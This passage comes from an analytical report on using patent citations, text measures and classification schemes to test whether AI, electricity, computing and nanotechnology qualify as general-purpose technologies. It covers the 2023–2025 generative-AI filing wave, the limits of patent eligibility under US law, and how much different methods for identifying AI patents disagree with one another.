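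Citations also mean different things in different countries. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse describe a comparison of 657,151 inventions with filings at both the American and European patent offices. American documents received more than 65 percent of the citations in the American versions and less than 40 percent in the European ones. The inventions were the same, so the gap reflects the offices' citation practices.

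A patent's breadth may also be a poor sign of its quality. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report a study of "wacky" patents, which an employee of the World Intellectual Property Organization had picked for their futility. These patents scored higher on generality than a control group. Citation counts identified important patents better, which supports Hall and Trajtenberg's decision to score only heavily cited patents.

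### Other traces in the same documents

Most studies use the list of references on a patent's front page, but patents also cite earlier patents in the description of the invention. Verluise and colleagues collected 49.5 million of these in-text citations and found that only about a quarter also appeared on the front page. Attorneys estimated that inventors supply 29 to 38 percent of in-text citations. Patents linked by an in-text citation also usually have more similar wording than patents linked by a front-page citation.

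In-text citations could also give earlier evidence about AI. American front-page citations are available only for granted patents, while the description becomes public with the application, even if the applicant later abandons it. But firms often cite their own work in the text. The citing and cited patents share an owner in 22 percent of in-text citations, compared with 9 percent of front-page citations, so a study of diffusion has to remove these self-citations. Verluise and colleagues suggest using in-text citations to measure generality but haven't tested the idea.

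Standard front-page citation measures also omit citations to published applications, which are a large and growing share of all citations, according to *Corrected Measures for Patent Citation Analysis*. This could hide part of a young technology's influence, because other inventors may cite an application before the office grants the patent.

Researchers can measure how similar patents are by their wording instead of their citations, but the choice of method can reverse the result. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the claims of more than 11 million American patents from 1836 to 2023. Inventions have grown less alike since 1900 by 1.5 standard deviations when measured with a neural language model, but more alike by the same amount when measured by word frequency. Ganguli and colleagues preferred the neural model because it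 did better on several tests, including recognising when two inventors had claimed the same invention. The decline in similarity that Kuhn and colleagues found would be more convincing if a second method confirmed it.

### Why AI developers may not patent

Nelson (2009), summarising earlier research, writes that patents miss some innovative activity and include inventions of little economic importance. Hall and colleagues point out that there are no systematic data on inventions without patents, so nobody knows how representative patents are.

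AI developers have several reasons not to file for patents. Suppose a company finds a cheaper way to train a model. A patent would require it to explain the method to its rivals, and it would have difficulty proving that one of them was using the method inside a private data centre. It could keep the method secret instead, although a rival may discover the same thing or hire someone who knows it. Publishing a paper would reveal the method but stop anyone else from patenting it later.

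OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), a study of patents on AI that generates text, images and other content. These filings cover product features, such as code generation and text editing, more than the underlying design of its models. WIPO infers that OpenAI competes through trade secrets and speed, with patents in a supporting role.

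WIPO's account of recent advances mentions models from five developers: OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Only Alphabet is among the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents, even though the smallest owner on that list has just 349 patent families. State Grid, China's largest electricity utility, has 1,144, slightly more than Alphabet's 1,083. A ranking of patent owners is therefore a poor guide to who builds the most capable models, but it may be a better guide to which companies are inventing uses for them. The presence of two Chinese power companies on the list fits what economists expect of a general-purpose technology.

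Patent citations can also miss the influence of openly released models. Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of their models, so a hospital-software firm can adapt one without licensing any patent. If the firm patents its product, the application may mention the model by name, but the examiner will look for earlier patents and may cite some on medical software that the firm never saw. The citations would then suggest that those patents influenced the product and would not show the model's influence.

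Firms can also gain knowledge through private agreements, such as an AI company's consulting contract with a university laboratory. *Lens or Prism?*, a study that matched patents to a survey of company laboratories, found that citations reflect what firms learn from public research through written sources but seem to miss more private and contractual exchanges.

AI researchers in biomedicine rarely cite patents. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 papers and found that 746, or 0.4 percent, had at least one reference labelled as a patent. Their method misses patents without that label, and many of the citations they found only gave background. Patents may still have been useful to these researchers, but a patent-based measure would capture little of what they read.

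### What American law allows

Some AI inventions don't qualify for a patent. American courts exclude abstract ideas, and much of machine learning can look like mathematics on a computer. Venable's *The § 101 Reset for 2026* (2025) traces the present uncertainty over what qualifies to two Supreme Court decisions, *Mayo* in 2012 and *Alice* in 2014. Under these decisions, an examiner asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds enough to turn that idea into a patentable invention. Running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable.

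In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this reasoning to machine learning. It rejected patents that used generic machine learning on a new kind of data, to schedule television broadcasts and live events, without improving the learning method. A general-purpose technology spreads when people use established methods in new fields, so patent records may miss the simplest examples of diffusion, which American law makes hard to patent.

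The patent office has meanwhile become more open to software and AI patents. In August 2025 it sent examiners a memorandum on software and AI that reinforced existing practice without setting new policy, according to Foley & Lardner's *USPTO Clarifies Eligibility Examination Standards for Software Innovations*. A bigger change came with *Ex parte Desjardins*, an internal appeal about training a model on one task and then measuring how important its parameters were. The office's appeal board had rejected the claims as ineligible. A review panel overruled the board because the claims applied mathematics in a way that improved how the model itself worked, according to Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math*. The office made the decision binding precedent and in December 2025 announced changes to the examiners' manual to reflect it.

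The courts are not bound by the patent office's view and may invalidate a patent that the office has granted. Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, describe a newer Federal Circuit decision that reinforced the limits on patents for machine-learning models, even as the office grew more permissive.

These changes make American trends harder to interpret. If grants for AI inventions rise from 2026, some of the increase may come from applications that the office would have rejected in 2024. The changes affect counts of published applications less, because applications become public whether or not they are granted, but a more lenient office also encourages companies to file. Applicants who expected rejections after *Alice* may also have described their inventions as improvements to machines, which could have moved some patents into different classes.

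### The generative AI filing wave

In its 2026 figures, WIPO counted about 14,000 new generative AI patent families for 2023, 18,862 for 2024 and 37,808 for 2025. The total for 2024 and 2025 was higher than the total for the decade from 2014 to 2023.

| Published patent families | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | about 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7 times |
| Published in two or more jurisdictions | 1,931 | 3,297 | 1.7 times |
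| Large language models | 881 | about 14,100 | 16 times |
| Inventors in the United States | about 1,185 | about 4,380 | 3.7 times |
| Inventors in Japan | 398 | 3,835 | 9.6 times |

Patent applications are published about 18 months after filing, so most of the families published in 2025 were probably filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. WIPO links the surge to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the growth in language-model patents may come from a change in vocabulary. WIPO sorted patents by the terms in their titles, abstracts and claims, and suggests that applicants now write "large language model" where they might once have written "autoregressive model".

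The Japanese figures depend heavily on one company. SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group, has 2,985 generative AI patent families, more than any other owner. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025. It had published only seven in the previous decade. If all of SoftBank's recent families had inventors in Japan, the rest of the country produced about 860 in 2025. Without SoftBank, Japan's growth since 2023 would then be about 47 percent a year instead of the 210 percent that WIPO reports. Worldwide, leaving SoftBank out lowers the growth from 2024 to 2025 from 100 percent to about 85 percent.

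A company's research can't plausibly grow from almost nothing to nearly 3,000 inventions in a year, but its filing policy can change that quickly. WIPO connects SoftBank's filings to a broader move into AI that includes computing centres, a Japanese language model and a large investment in OpenAI. A large stock of patents could help SoftBank in lawsuits and licence talks, as it helped semiconductor firms in the 1980s, and could also block competitors. The filings are good evidence that SoftBank decided in 2023 to establish itself in generative AI, but much weaker evidence of how many useful things its engineers had invented.

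Foreign filing offers a partial check, because an owner usually pays to file in another country only for inventions it expects to sell there. Only about 9 percent of the families from 2025 were public in two or more jurisdictions, down from about 14 percent in 2023. WIPO attributes the low share to Chinese applicants, who account for most of the families and file mainly at home, and to the many owners who add other countries later. Owners of the 2023 families have had two more years to do this, so timing may explain part of the drop. An invention filed in only one country can still be valuable, since a Chinese power company may have no reason to protect a grid-control method in Brazil.

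Researchers can limit the effect of filing waves by reporting results with and without the largest owner, and by leaving out citations between patents with the same owner. Otherwise, a few thousand related filings that cite one another could make a technology look influential. Researchers can also check whether owners pay to keep their patents in force, though this is an imperfect test of value. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report that 37 percent of the most-cited tenth of American patents from 1991 lapsed. For SoftBank's patents, evidence from renewals and other owners' citations will take years to accumulate.

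## What the indicators say about electricity, computing and other past technologies

Patent citations are a noisy record of who learned from whom, but an indicator built on them could still be useful if it correctly classified technologies whose history economists already know. Several studies have tested indicators this way. Computing has generally done well, while electricity, the textbook general-purpose technology, has passed some tests and failed others.

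### Computing

Hall and Trajtenberg's top-fifth rule combined generality, the generality of the citing patents and class growth. It selected 20 of the 780 highly cited patents under at least one of the five classifications. Eighteen of the 20 concerned information and communication technology. Seven covered software with windows or software built from reusable "objects", four covered internet commerce and communication, and the rest covered audio and video, handheld computers, telecommunications and chip manufacturing. The other two, both from 1970, covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process for dissolving polymers that is useful in papermaking and sewage treatment. Hall and Trajtenberg called the exercise a "qualified success".

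The growth condition had a large effect on which patents were selected. Ranking the patents by generality alone put six to ten chemistry patents in the top 20, depending on the classification, and at most two from computing. Drug and medical patents made up a third of the 780, but the stitches were the only ones among them to meet all three conditions. The classes of the 20 selected patents were growing by 13 to 30 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the class of a typical cited patent. The fastest-growing classes were mostly in data processing throughout the period. The rule therefore favoured computing partly because computing firms were filing so many patents, some of them to defend against lawsuits.

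The patents selected also depended on the classification used. Twelve of the 20 met the conditions under only one of the five classifications, and only the polymer process, a way to dissolve polymers, met them under all five. Ranking patents by agreement between classifications would therefore make that process the best candidate for a general-purpose technology from three decades of American invention.

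One of the selected patents, which Charles Freeny applied for in 1983, covers a system that copied information onto physical objects in a shop once the owner of the information had sent an authorisation code. Later owners asserted the patent against Microsoft and Apple over internet commerce, which Freeny probably did not have in mind. Hall and Trajtenberg treat the growth and variety of later citations to such patents as signs that a general-purpose technology is spreading in related fields. They don't argue that the patents are its source.

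### Electricity

In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) applied citation measures to 1920s patents owned by publicly traded companies. Electricity scored lower than expected on breadth because patents in other fields cited electrical inventions less often than chemical and mechanical ones. It also scored lower on total citations, which they took as a sign of how strongly an invention spurs others. They rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

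Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, suggest that the test may favour technologies close to science, whatever their economic effects, and that the chemical and mechanical industries were more "science-based" than electricity. "Science-based" is a surprising description of mechanical engineering in the 1920s. The American patent classification system has many closely related chemical classes, which offers a simpler explanation for the chemical results but not for the mechanical ones.

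The age of the patents may matter more. Computerised citation records begin in 1975, so they show only whether inventors were still citing a 1920s patent half a century later. In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, a study of American electrical patents between 1860 and 1930, Petralia (2017) points out that such tests assume that direct citations fully capture the knowledge in a patent and that citation habits are stable enough for the trail to survive. A motor controller from 1925, for example, might have changed the design of machine tools in the 1930s and been obsolete by 1950. Inventors would have had little reason to cite it in 1980, although it did exactly what a general-purpose technology should do.

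The sample also starts late. By the mid-1920s, manufacturers had been using electricity to drive machinery for about 40 years, so many patents from that decade may have refined a mature technology. If the most influential inventions came earlier, they would not be in the sample.

Other economists objected to using patents at all. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argues that productivity effects require other methods, and uses cointegration analysis, which tests whether two quantities have a stable long-run relationship. It finds that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in the broad branches of Swedish industry that used electricity for several purposes. This is evidence that electricity mattered to its users, but not that it prompted them to invent.

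Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electricity with information technology mainly through economic data. They measured improvement by how fast equipment prices fell. For each manufacturing sector, they measured breadth by electricity's share of horsepower and information technology's share of investment. They measured the effect on invention by patents and the number of companies joining the stock market. An earlier summary by Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) reports that electricity spread more widely, while information technology was clearly ahead in improvement and in prompting new inventions. A threshold that admitted only technologies that improve as fast as computers would therefore exclude electricity, even though both are standard examples of general-purpose technologies.

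### Words and claims instead of citations

*Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia 2020) addresses the electricity puzzle by measuring each of the three criteria with information from the technology's own time instead of relying on citations.

The indicator for improvement is the growth rate of patenting. Between 1850 and 1930, electrical and electronic patents rose from about 1 percent of American patents to almost 10 percent, according to Petralia's 2017 draft. Mechanical patents fell from 40 to 36 percent over the same period, and chemical patents rose from 10 to 12 percent. Using shares of all patents avoids mistaking a general increase in patenting for rapid growth in one technology.

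To measure a technology's range of use, a text-mining program searches all available patent documents for vocabulary specific to that technology. For example, a 1915 patent might describe a loom that stops when an electrical contact detects a broken thread. The patent office might class it only under weaving, and its inventor might never have seen an electrical patent, but words such as "electromagnet" would still show that the loom uses electricity. If such words appear in patents on looms, pumps, ovens and printing presses, the technology has a wide range of uses.

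The indicator for complementarity is how often the same patent claims different technologies. If the loom's inventor also claimed a new type of electromagnet, the patent would combine weaving with electrical engineering. The text measure would count the loom with or without that claim, because it includes inventors who only use the technology, while the claims measure is meant to find inventions that add something in both fields.

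These measures avoid the long wait for citations, and they work for the nineteenth century, where citation records are poor. But a word in a patent may only be background, and vocabulary changes over time. For example, patents on steam engines would contain "boiler" long after the engine had stopped prompting invention, while a new technology may not yet have settled names. The patent classes also contain some hindsight, because the American patent office reclassifies older patents when it creates or redefines a class. This makes long comparisons possible, but an economist in 1890 would not have had the electrical classes that researchers use today.

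By these measures, electricity met the criteria in Petralia's 2017 draft. The 2020 paper evaluates the indicators on electrical and electronic technology in the early twentieth century and on computers and communications in a later period, then proposes a simple way to identify general-purpose technologies. Goldfarb and colleagues have since compared Petralia's approach with their own method, which relies on job postings. Petralia reached the opposite conclusion about electricity from Moser and Nicholas, who also used American patents but with a different sample and different indicators.

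Petralia also found that sectors with faster adoption of general-purpose technologies grew more. "Adoption" here means the number of patents a sector produces in the technology, so it measures invention, not purchases of motors or computers. The theory predicts this link, but causation could also run the other way, because a sector that is growing for some other reason can hire more engineers, who will file more patents.

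County-level evidence gives the link some support. The 2017 draft matched patents to the counties where their inventors or owners lived, and then to census records. Between 1860 and 1930, counties where electrical invention spread had higher income per person and higher wages. Petralia allowed for two other possible causes of growth, the presence of the state and natural resources, using the numbers of post offices and working mineral deposits as proxies. *GPTs and growth* (Petralia 2021) focuses on the 1920s and reaches a similar result for growth and wages. Comparing counties gives far more cases than comparing countries, but inventors also move to prosperous places, which would produce some of the same pattern.

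### A search across every field

All the tests above except Hall and Trajtenberg's started from a famous technology. Koutroumpis and colleagues instead compared 34 fields over most of the twentieth century, using about 54 million patents. Control technology stood out. It covers the electrical and mechanical devices that manage machinery, such as a hydraulic timer from 1969. Control patents received more citations than the average for all fields throughout the period.

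The influence of electrical engineering as a whole stayed near the average until about 1970 and then climbed, with digital communications rising fastest. Computer technology was above average after 1970, especially in the 1990s, but its influence was weaker and less persistent than that of control technology. Electrical machinery, the field closest to the motors that remade American factories, showed no lasting difference from the average. Moser and Nicholas found a similar result using a different method and different data. However, the records start in 1920 and the model adjusts for the size of each field, which may hide some of electricity's influence.

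The study also shows how one technology can replace another inside a field, as when machine controls became electronic. Before 1970, patents that combined instruments with mechanical engineering received about 5.1 more citations than other patents with similar characteristics, and those that combined instruments with electrical engineering received about 4.2 more. After 1970, the mechanical advantage fell to about 4.8 and the electrical one rose to about 5.3. The change was proportionally larger for citations from other sectors, where the mechanical advantage fell from 1.4 to 1.1 and the electrical one rose from 1.3 to 1.7.

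Koutroumpis and colleagues call technologies like these "invention machines" because they help people in other fields invent. They note that economists have paid little attention to control instruments. The result could reflect something historians missed or a quirk of how inventors cite control patents, and the data are not enough to tell which.

### Gene splicing and nanotechnology

The Cohen–Boyer method, which lets biologists combine genetic material from different organisms, became one of the foundations of biotechnology. Petralia reports that Feldman and Yoon (2012) studied it with patent data and found that it had characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The method was already one of the best-known inventions in its field when they chose it, so their finding shows that the indicators respond to a major invention, but not whether the indicators would have identified it among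 the thousands of other biological patents of its time.

Nanotechnology, which works with structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across, was a harder case because nobody yet knew whether it would become general-purpose. Youtie and colleagues compared its generality with that of computing, which they treated as general-purpose, and drugs, which they did not. Among patents from 1990, nanotechnology scored 0.62 by US patent class, computing 0.61 and drugs 0.39. By international class, nanotechnology's lead over computing was much larger, at 0.64 against 0.44. Across four years and three classifications, it scored higher than computing in ten of twelve comparisons. Each yearly figure for nanotechnology is based on only 287 to 411 patents.

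Graham and Iacopetta repeated the comparison with more data and three definitions of a nanotechnology patent. A special class at the American patent office contained 4,216 American patents, a keyword list from the Georgia Institute of Technology matched 9,707, and a special class at the European Patent Office contained 10,148. Only 576 patents met all three definitions, out of nearly 20,000 that met at least one.

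| Average generality by period of issue | 1986–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American patents | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Information technology, broad definition | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Software | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Nanotechnology, American class | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Nanotechnology, keywords | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Nanotechnology, European class | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

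The three nanotechnology scores are close despite the small overlap, so the high score doesn't depend on one definition. The comparison with computing, however, depends on what counts as computing. Nanotechnology was more general than information technology as a whole, but it was about level with software in the early 1990s and behind it later in the decade.

Graham and Iacopetta's separate measure of innovation spawning, the share of patents in each class that cite the technology, showed a larger difference. In the few classes that relied most on information technology, between half and four-fifths of patents cited it. The figure was 20 to 25 percent for the combustion engine and only 7 to 9 percent for nanotechnology, up from below 2 percent about a decade earlier. If the trends continued, nanotechnology would need more than half a century to reach information technology's level in such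 classes. Nanotechnology's influence was spread more evenly, however. In the class at the 90th percentile, which ranks above nine-tenths of all classes, the two technologies were level by the end of the period.

### What would count as a failed test

Economists have no independent way to confirm which technologies are general-purpose, so a surprising result could mean that the technology isn't one, that the indicator is flawed, or that the definition is wrong. Medical researchers can count a test's missed cases and false positives if they have another way to find out who is ill.

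When patent indicators do not show electricity to be a general-purpose technology, researchers can doubt either electricity's status or the evidence. Moser and Nicholas accepted the indicators and rejected electricity as a general-purpose technology. Youtie and colleagues suspected that the test was biased, and the 2007 defence of electricity called for different evidence. Petralia designed new patent indicators, reasoning that if patent data could not produce the expected picture for electricity or computing, either the criteria or the usefulness of patents was in doubt. Each response is reasonable, but together they mean that almost no result could show that the whole approach has failed.

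It is just as uncertain which technologies are not general-purpose. Graham and Iacopetta chose the combustion engine as their comparison partly because, they said, nobody had proposed it as a general-purpose technology. Yet their introduction names it alongside steam and electricity as a "game changing" innovation. Its rising curve could therefore be a false positive, or the engine could have been more general than they assumed.

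Researchers have also changed the criteria to fit the candidates. In the original theory, a general-purpose technology performs a generic function, such as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine. Graham and Iacopetta found no such function in nanotechnology and argued that the requirement was unnecessary, citing steel as a historical example. Steel production in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium rose from about 125,000 tons in 1861 to 32 million in 1913, and engineers used steel in machines, ships and buildings. They may be right about steel, but if researchers can add a technology to the list by relaxing a criterion, the list cannot be an independent check on the indicators.

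There is also no agreed threshold for the generality index. Hall and Trajtenberg's top fifth was a practical choice, and the theory sets no minimum. Statistical significance is a poor substitute. Among patents from 1991 to 1995, information technology scored 0.07 above the average for all patents. This difference was highly significant, but the samples were so large that a gap of about 0.003 would also have been significant. The observed gap is only about a quarter of the standard deviation among individual patents, so whether it is big enough is debatable.

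An indicator can easily look successful by chance when it is tested on only a few famous cases. Suppose a researcher tests an indicator on four technologies, two that economists call general-purpose and two that they don't. An uninformative indicator would rank the right two on top one time in six. If the researcher tried five unrelated indicators of this kind, the chance that at least one would look perfect would be about 60 percent. Petralia's indicators rest on a clear theory, so they are less exposed to this problem than indicators found by a blind search. But Petralia evaluated them in the 2020 paper on the two most famous cases, which gives little evidence of how often they would give a false alarm.

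Economic growth is the wrong test for economists who define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics, though Petralia's results for sectors and counties suggest it could serve as an independent check. Electricity might not pass that test anyway. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century and found no generalised productivity boost from the spread of electric power.

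Generality scores are also hard to use as an early warning. Youtie and colleagues found it encouraging that software patents from 1975 to 1979 already had scores of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.49 for all patents. But many of the citations behind those scores came years later, and an analyst in 1980 would have had almost none of them.

A stricter test would use only the records that existed at a chosen date, such as the end of 1985. The researcher would fix the indicators and threshold in advance, score every field rather than a selected few, and then see which fields later inventors drew on most. This would show whether the indicators can predict later use, though it would not settle which technologies count as general-purpose. Koutroumpis and colleagues, who had the widest data, acknowledge that they could identify influential patents only after the fact and had no robust method for predicting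 new ones.

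## How the definition of an AI patent changes the result

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the American nor the Chinese patent office officially marks which patents count as AI, so researchers have to decide for themselves. Tests on electricity and computing, by contrast, could start from fields that patent offices had already defined.

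Researchers could label a patent on a tractor whose camera tells weeds from crops as either an AI patent or a farm patent. The first label adds a farm machine to the AI set. If they choose the second and the patent cites AI work, they may count it as evidence that AI has prompted invention in agriculture. The label therefore determines which criterion for a general-purpose technology the patent supports.

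### Four ways to find an AI patent

Hötte and colleagues (*Industrial and Corporate Change*, 2026) applied four methods to all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

The simplest method is to search patents for keywords. In 2018, the economist Iain Cockburn and colleagues published a list of more than 40 terms covering symbolic systems, learning algorithms and robotics. Hötte and colleagues searched the title, abstract, claims and description of every patent for these terms and found 54,145 patents. Four of the terms, "machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition", account for most of them. The list does not include "large language model", so the search would miss a recent patent that used that phrase but none of the listed terms.

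The second method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one paper that the Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, classifies as artificial intelligence. This gives 178,004 patents. The method can find only inventions that cite science, and about a third of American patents granted in 2019 cited any. It also finds patents in unexpected industries. Drug manufacturing accounts for 17 percent of this set, compared with 1 percent of each of the other sets.

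WIPO published the third method in 2019 after patent experts had checked it. The method identifies AI patents by their class, their keywords, or a combination of the two. It finds 158,652 patents, 95 percent of them in the "Physics" section of the CPC, which includes computing. Hötte and colleagues attribute that high share to the method's rules, which select for that section.

The fourth method is a machine-learning classifier that researchers at the American patent office trained to recognise AI patents. They gave it examples of AI patents in eight subfields, such as speech, vision and AI hardware, along with a random selection of other patents. The classifier learned from citations and the wording of the abstracts and claims. It labels 595,047 patents as AI, eleven times as many as the keyword search.

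Because the classifier uses citations, a tractor patent that cites AI patents probably has a better chance of being labelled AI itself. If it is, it no longer counts as an outside invention that builds on AI, so a broad definition can hide some of the evidence of AI's influence on other fields.

### How little the methods agree

The four methods together label about 732,000 patents as AI, but only 10,062 of these, or 1.37 percent, are in all four sets. This percentage slightly overstates the disagreement, because the overlap cannot be larger than the smallest set, which is the keyword set. If the other three methods had also labeled every keyword patent as AI, the overlap would have been about 7 percent. Only 19 percent of the keyword patents are in all three other sets.

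The disagreement is still large. The sizes of the sets imply that at least two-thirds of the 732,000 patents were labelled AI by only one method. Even the office's very large set leaves out about 137,000 patents that another method includes.

The estimated share of American patents that concern AI therefore depends on the method used to identify them. Estimates for patents granted in 2019 range from 3 to 17 percent, up from 1 or 2 percent in the 1990s. The patent office's classifier gives the highest estimate, 16.6 percent.

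The definition of an AI patent also affects estimates of how much AI invention relies on publicly funded research. This matters for policy because economists use the general-purpose label to argue for public support. Among patents from 2010 to 2017, 52 percent of those identified through scientific citations had public support, compared with 22 percent of those identified by the classifier.

### Growth that depends on the method

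Hötte and colleagues conclude that all four sets are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology and that the keyword set fits best. Their main comparison is between the four sets, but the appendix to an earlier draft also gives the indicators for all American patents and for several single fields, including computing, so readers can check whether AI stands out.

| Set of patents, 1990–2019 | Average yearly growth | Generality index, 9 broad sections | Generality index, 674 fine classes | Fine classes citing the average patent | Classes assigned to the average patent |
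|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 12% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 9.3 | 1.61 |
| Citations to AI science | 15% | 0.77 | 0.96 | 7.8 | 1.64 |
| WIPO's rules | 14% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 8.4 | 1.64 |
| US office's classifier | 13% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 7.5 | 1.43 |
| All patents | 5% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 5.3 | 1.54 |
| Computing patents | 13% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 1.62 |

The last column uses a middle level of the classification, with 136 classes.

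AI patents grew much faster than patents in general under every method. But computing patents also grew quickly, by 13 percent a year, so the growth indicator cannot distinguish AI from computing, the field it came out of.

Whether growth in AI patenting sped up or slowed down depends on the definition of an AI patent. Keyword patents grew by an average of 9 percent a year in the 1990s and 21 percent a year in the 2010s. Between the same two decades, average annual growth in patents that cite AI science fell from 26 percent to 11 percent.

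Hindsight may explain part of the keyword boom. Cockburn and colleagues drew up their list in 2018, near the end of the period, when it was already clear that neural networks had succeeded. A list from 1990 would have contained more terms for approaches that later faded, and the patents matching it would probably have grown more slowly. Hötte and colleagues warn that the high scores may reflect the recent dominance of a narrow set of buzzwords.

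To see whether AI also prompted inventions in other fields, Hötte and colleagues counted patents that cite AI patents but are not AI patents themselves. In the 2010s the number of these patents grew by 6 to 10 percent a year, depending on the method, compared with their estimate of 8 percent for all patents. AI's influence outside its own field was therefore growing, but at roughly the same pace as patenting in general. The faster averages for earlier years mean little. For example, patents citing the WIPO set appear to have grown by 538 percent a year in the 1990s because the data start in 1990 and the count began close to zero.

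### Narrower and broader than the average patent

All American patents together score higher than any AI set on the generality index, but the average American patent is cited by fewer classes than the average patent in any AI set. Both results can hold because the index pools all the citations to a set, while the class count is averaged over individual patents.

Suppose the whole patent record consisted of four patents, on a pump, a dye, a shoe and a lamp, each with ten citations from a single class, and no two cited by the same class. The pooled citations would split evenly over four classes, for an index of 0.75, but the patents would average only one citing class each. Now suppose the AI set was a single patent with eight citations from communications, one from medicine and one from vehicles. Its index would be lower, at 0.34, but it would have three citing classes.

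The real data seem to show a similar pattern. The typical AI patent is cited in more fields than the typical patent, but most citations to AI patents come from a few fields, probably those close to computing. Patents as a whole cover products as different as pumps, dyes and shoes, so citations to them come from a much wider range of fields.

The index does not show that AI fails the test, since computing scores only 0.70. AI passes on the other measure, but that result is also uncertain because the measure favours heavily cited patents, and computing patents tend to be heavily cited.

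Part of AI's lead on that measure arises because uncited patents, which lower the average, are more common outside AI. When the fields are the nine broad sections, patents in the classifier's set are cited by patents in 2.38 sections on average, compared with 2.14 for all patents. Among patents with at least one citation, the averages are nearly equal, at 2.83 and 2.81. The classifier's set still leads at the finest level, with 8.6 classes against 6.7, and the keyword set keeps a clear lead at every level.

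Comparing AI with another single field is fairer than comparing it with everything. All four AI sets score higher than computing on the index and on the number of citing classes. Economists generally accept computing as a general-purpose technology, so this is the study's best argument that AI qualifies as widely used.

One weakness of the argument is that a high score on the index can come from either one technology that spread widely or a label that covers many technologies. Patents on climate technologies, another of the benchmarks, score 0.81 and have 7.9 citing classes, about as many as AI patents, yet climate technology is not a single general-purpose invention. Patent offices add the climate tag to inventions in many industries, and Hötte and colleagues note that such patents are diverse by construction.

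The same problem affects the ranking of the AI sets. The keyword set has the highest generality but is also the most mixed. About 31 percent of its patents are in the section for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4 percent of those in the classifier set. The word "robot" probably brings in many of them. Some of the keyword set's generality may therefore come from putting factory robots and neural networks in the same set.

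### Scores near the ceiling

The generality index is less informative when the classes are finer. With 674 classes, the four AI sets get near-perfect scores of 0.95 to 0.97, but all patents together score 0.98, and wireless communication, a rather specialised field, scores 0.91. Almost any field will score above 0.9 when it has hundreds of thousands of citations that can fall into hundreds of classes.

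The high scores also make real differences look small. The number of equally large classes that would produce a given index is 1/(1 − index). An index of 0.95 corresponds to 20 equal classes and 0.98 to 50, so the 0.03 gap in the table means the citations are more than twice as spread out, though rounding makes the exact numbers uncertain. The differences are easier to see with nine broad sections. The classifier's 0.73 is equivalent to 3.7 equal sections, the keyword set's 0.81 to 5.3 and the 0.83 for all patents to 5.9.

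A report that quotes AI's generality as 0.97 without a benchmark has therefore told its readers almost nothing.

### Combining with other technologies

The number of classes assigned to each patent, the indicator for complementarity, gives the least support for AI as a general-purpose technology. At the middle level of the classification, three of the AI sets average 1.61 to 1.64 classes per patent, compared with 1.54 for all patents and 1.62 for computing patents. The classifier's patents average 1.43, and they are also below the average for all patents at the broad and fine levels.

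Hötte and colleagues found that the number rose in the second half of the 2010s, most in the WIPO set, but it also rose for patents in general. This evidence suggests that, at least up to 2019, AI inventors were no more likely than other computing inventors to combine their work with a distant field.

The classifier's set may score low only because it includes patents that have little to do with AI. That depends on how accurate the classifier is, which is a separate dispute.

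### Who owns AI patents

The general-purpose argument for public support weakens if a few companies capture the benefits, so Hötte and colleagues also measured how concentrated AI patent ownership is. IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the five largest owners in all four sets of patents. IBM alone holds 5 to 9 percent of the company-owned patents.

AI patents are less concentrated among a few firms than the study's abstract suggests. The four largest owners hold 12 percent of company patents in the keyword set and 18 percent in the classifier's set. The Herfindahl index ranges from 0.007 to 0.014, equivalent to about 140 and 70 equal-sized firms respectively. Concentration did not increase over the three decades by any of the methods.

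The definition affects results on ownership less than those on growth or public funding, but it does change which companies rank among the largest owners. Samsung is among the five largest owners under three methods, but it is not among the ten largest owners of patents that cite AI science, a list that includes Apple instead.

Low concentration in patents is weak evidence about concentration in AI today. The patent data end in 2019, before ChatGPT, and do not cover the chips, data and computing centres that companies need to train large models.

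### How accurate the classifiers are

Fang and colleagues estimate that only 40.5 percent of the patents that the US patent office's classifier labels as AI really are AI (its precision). They estimate that it finds 37.5 percent of the real AI patents (its recall).

If those rates applied to the 595,047 patents in Hötte and colleagues' set, only about 241,000 would be AI patents, and the classifier would have missed another 402,000. The true total would be about 643,000, 8 percent above the classifier's count, because the wrongly included patents and the missed ones nearly cancel out. An estimate of AI's share of all patents could therefore be roughly right even if most of the patents labelled as AI were not. The errors do not cancel out in this way for the citation indicators, because those depend on which patents are in the set.

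Fang and colleagues built a replacement by taking a language model that other researchers had trained on patent texts and training it further on the office's hand-labelled examples, with a separate classifier for each subfield. They report 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall.

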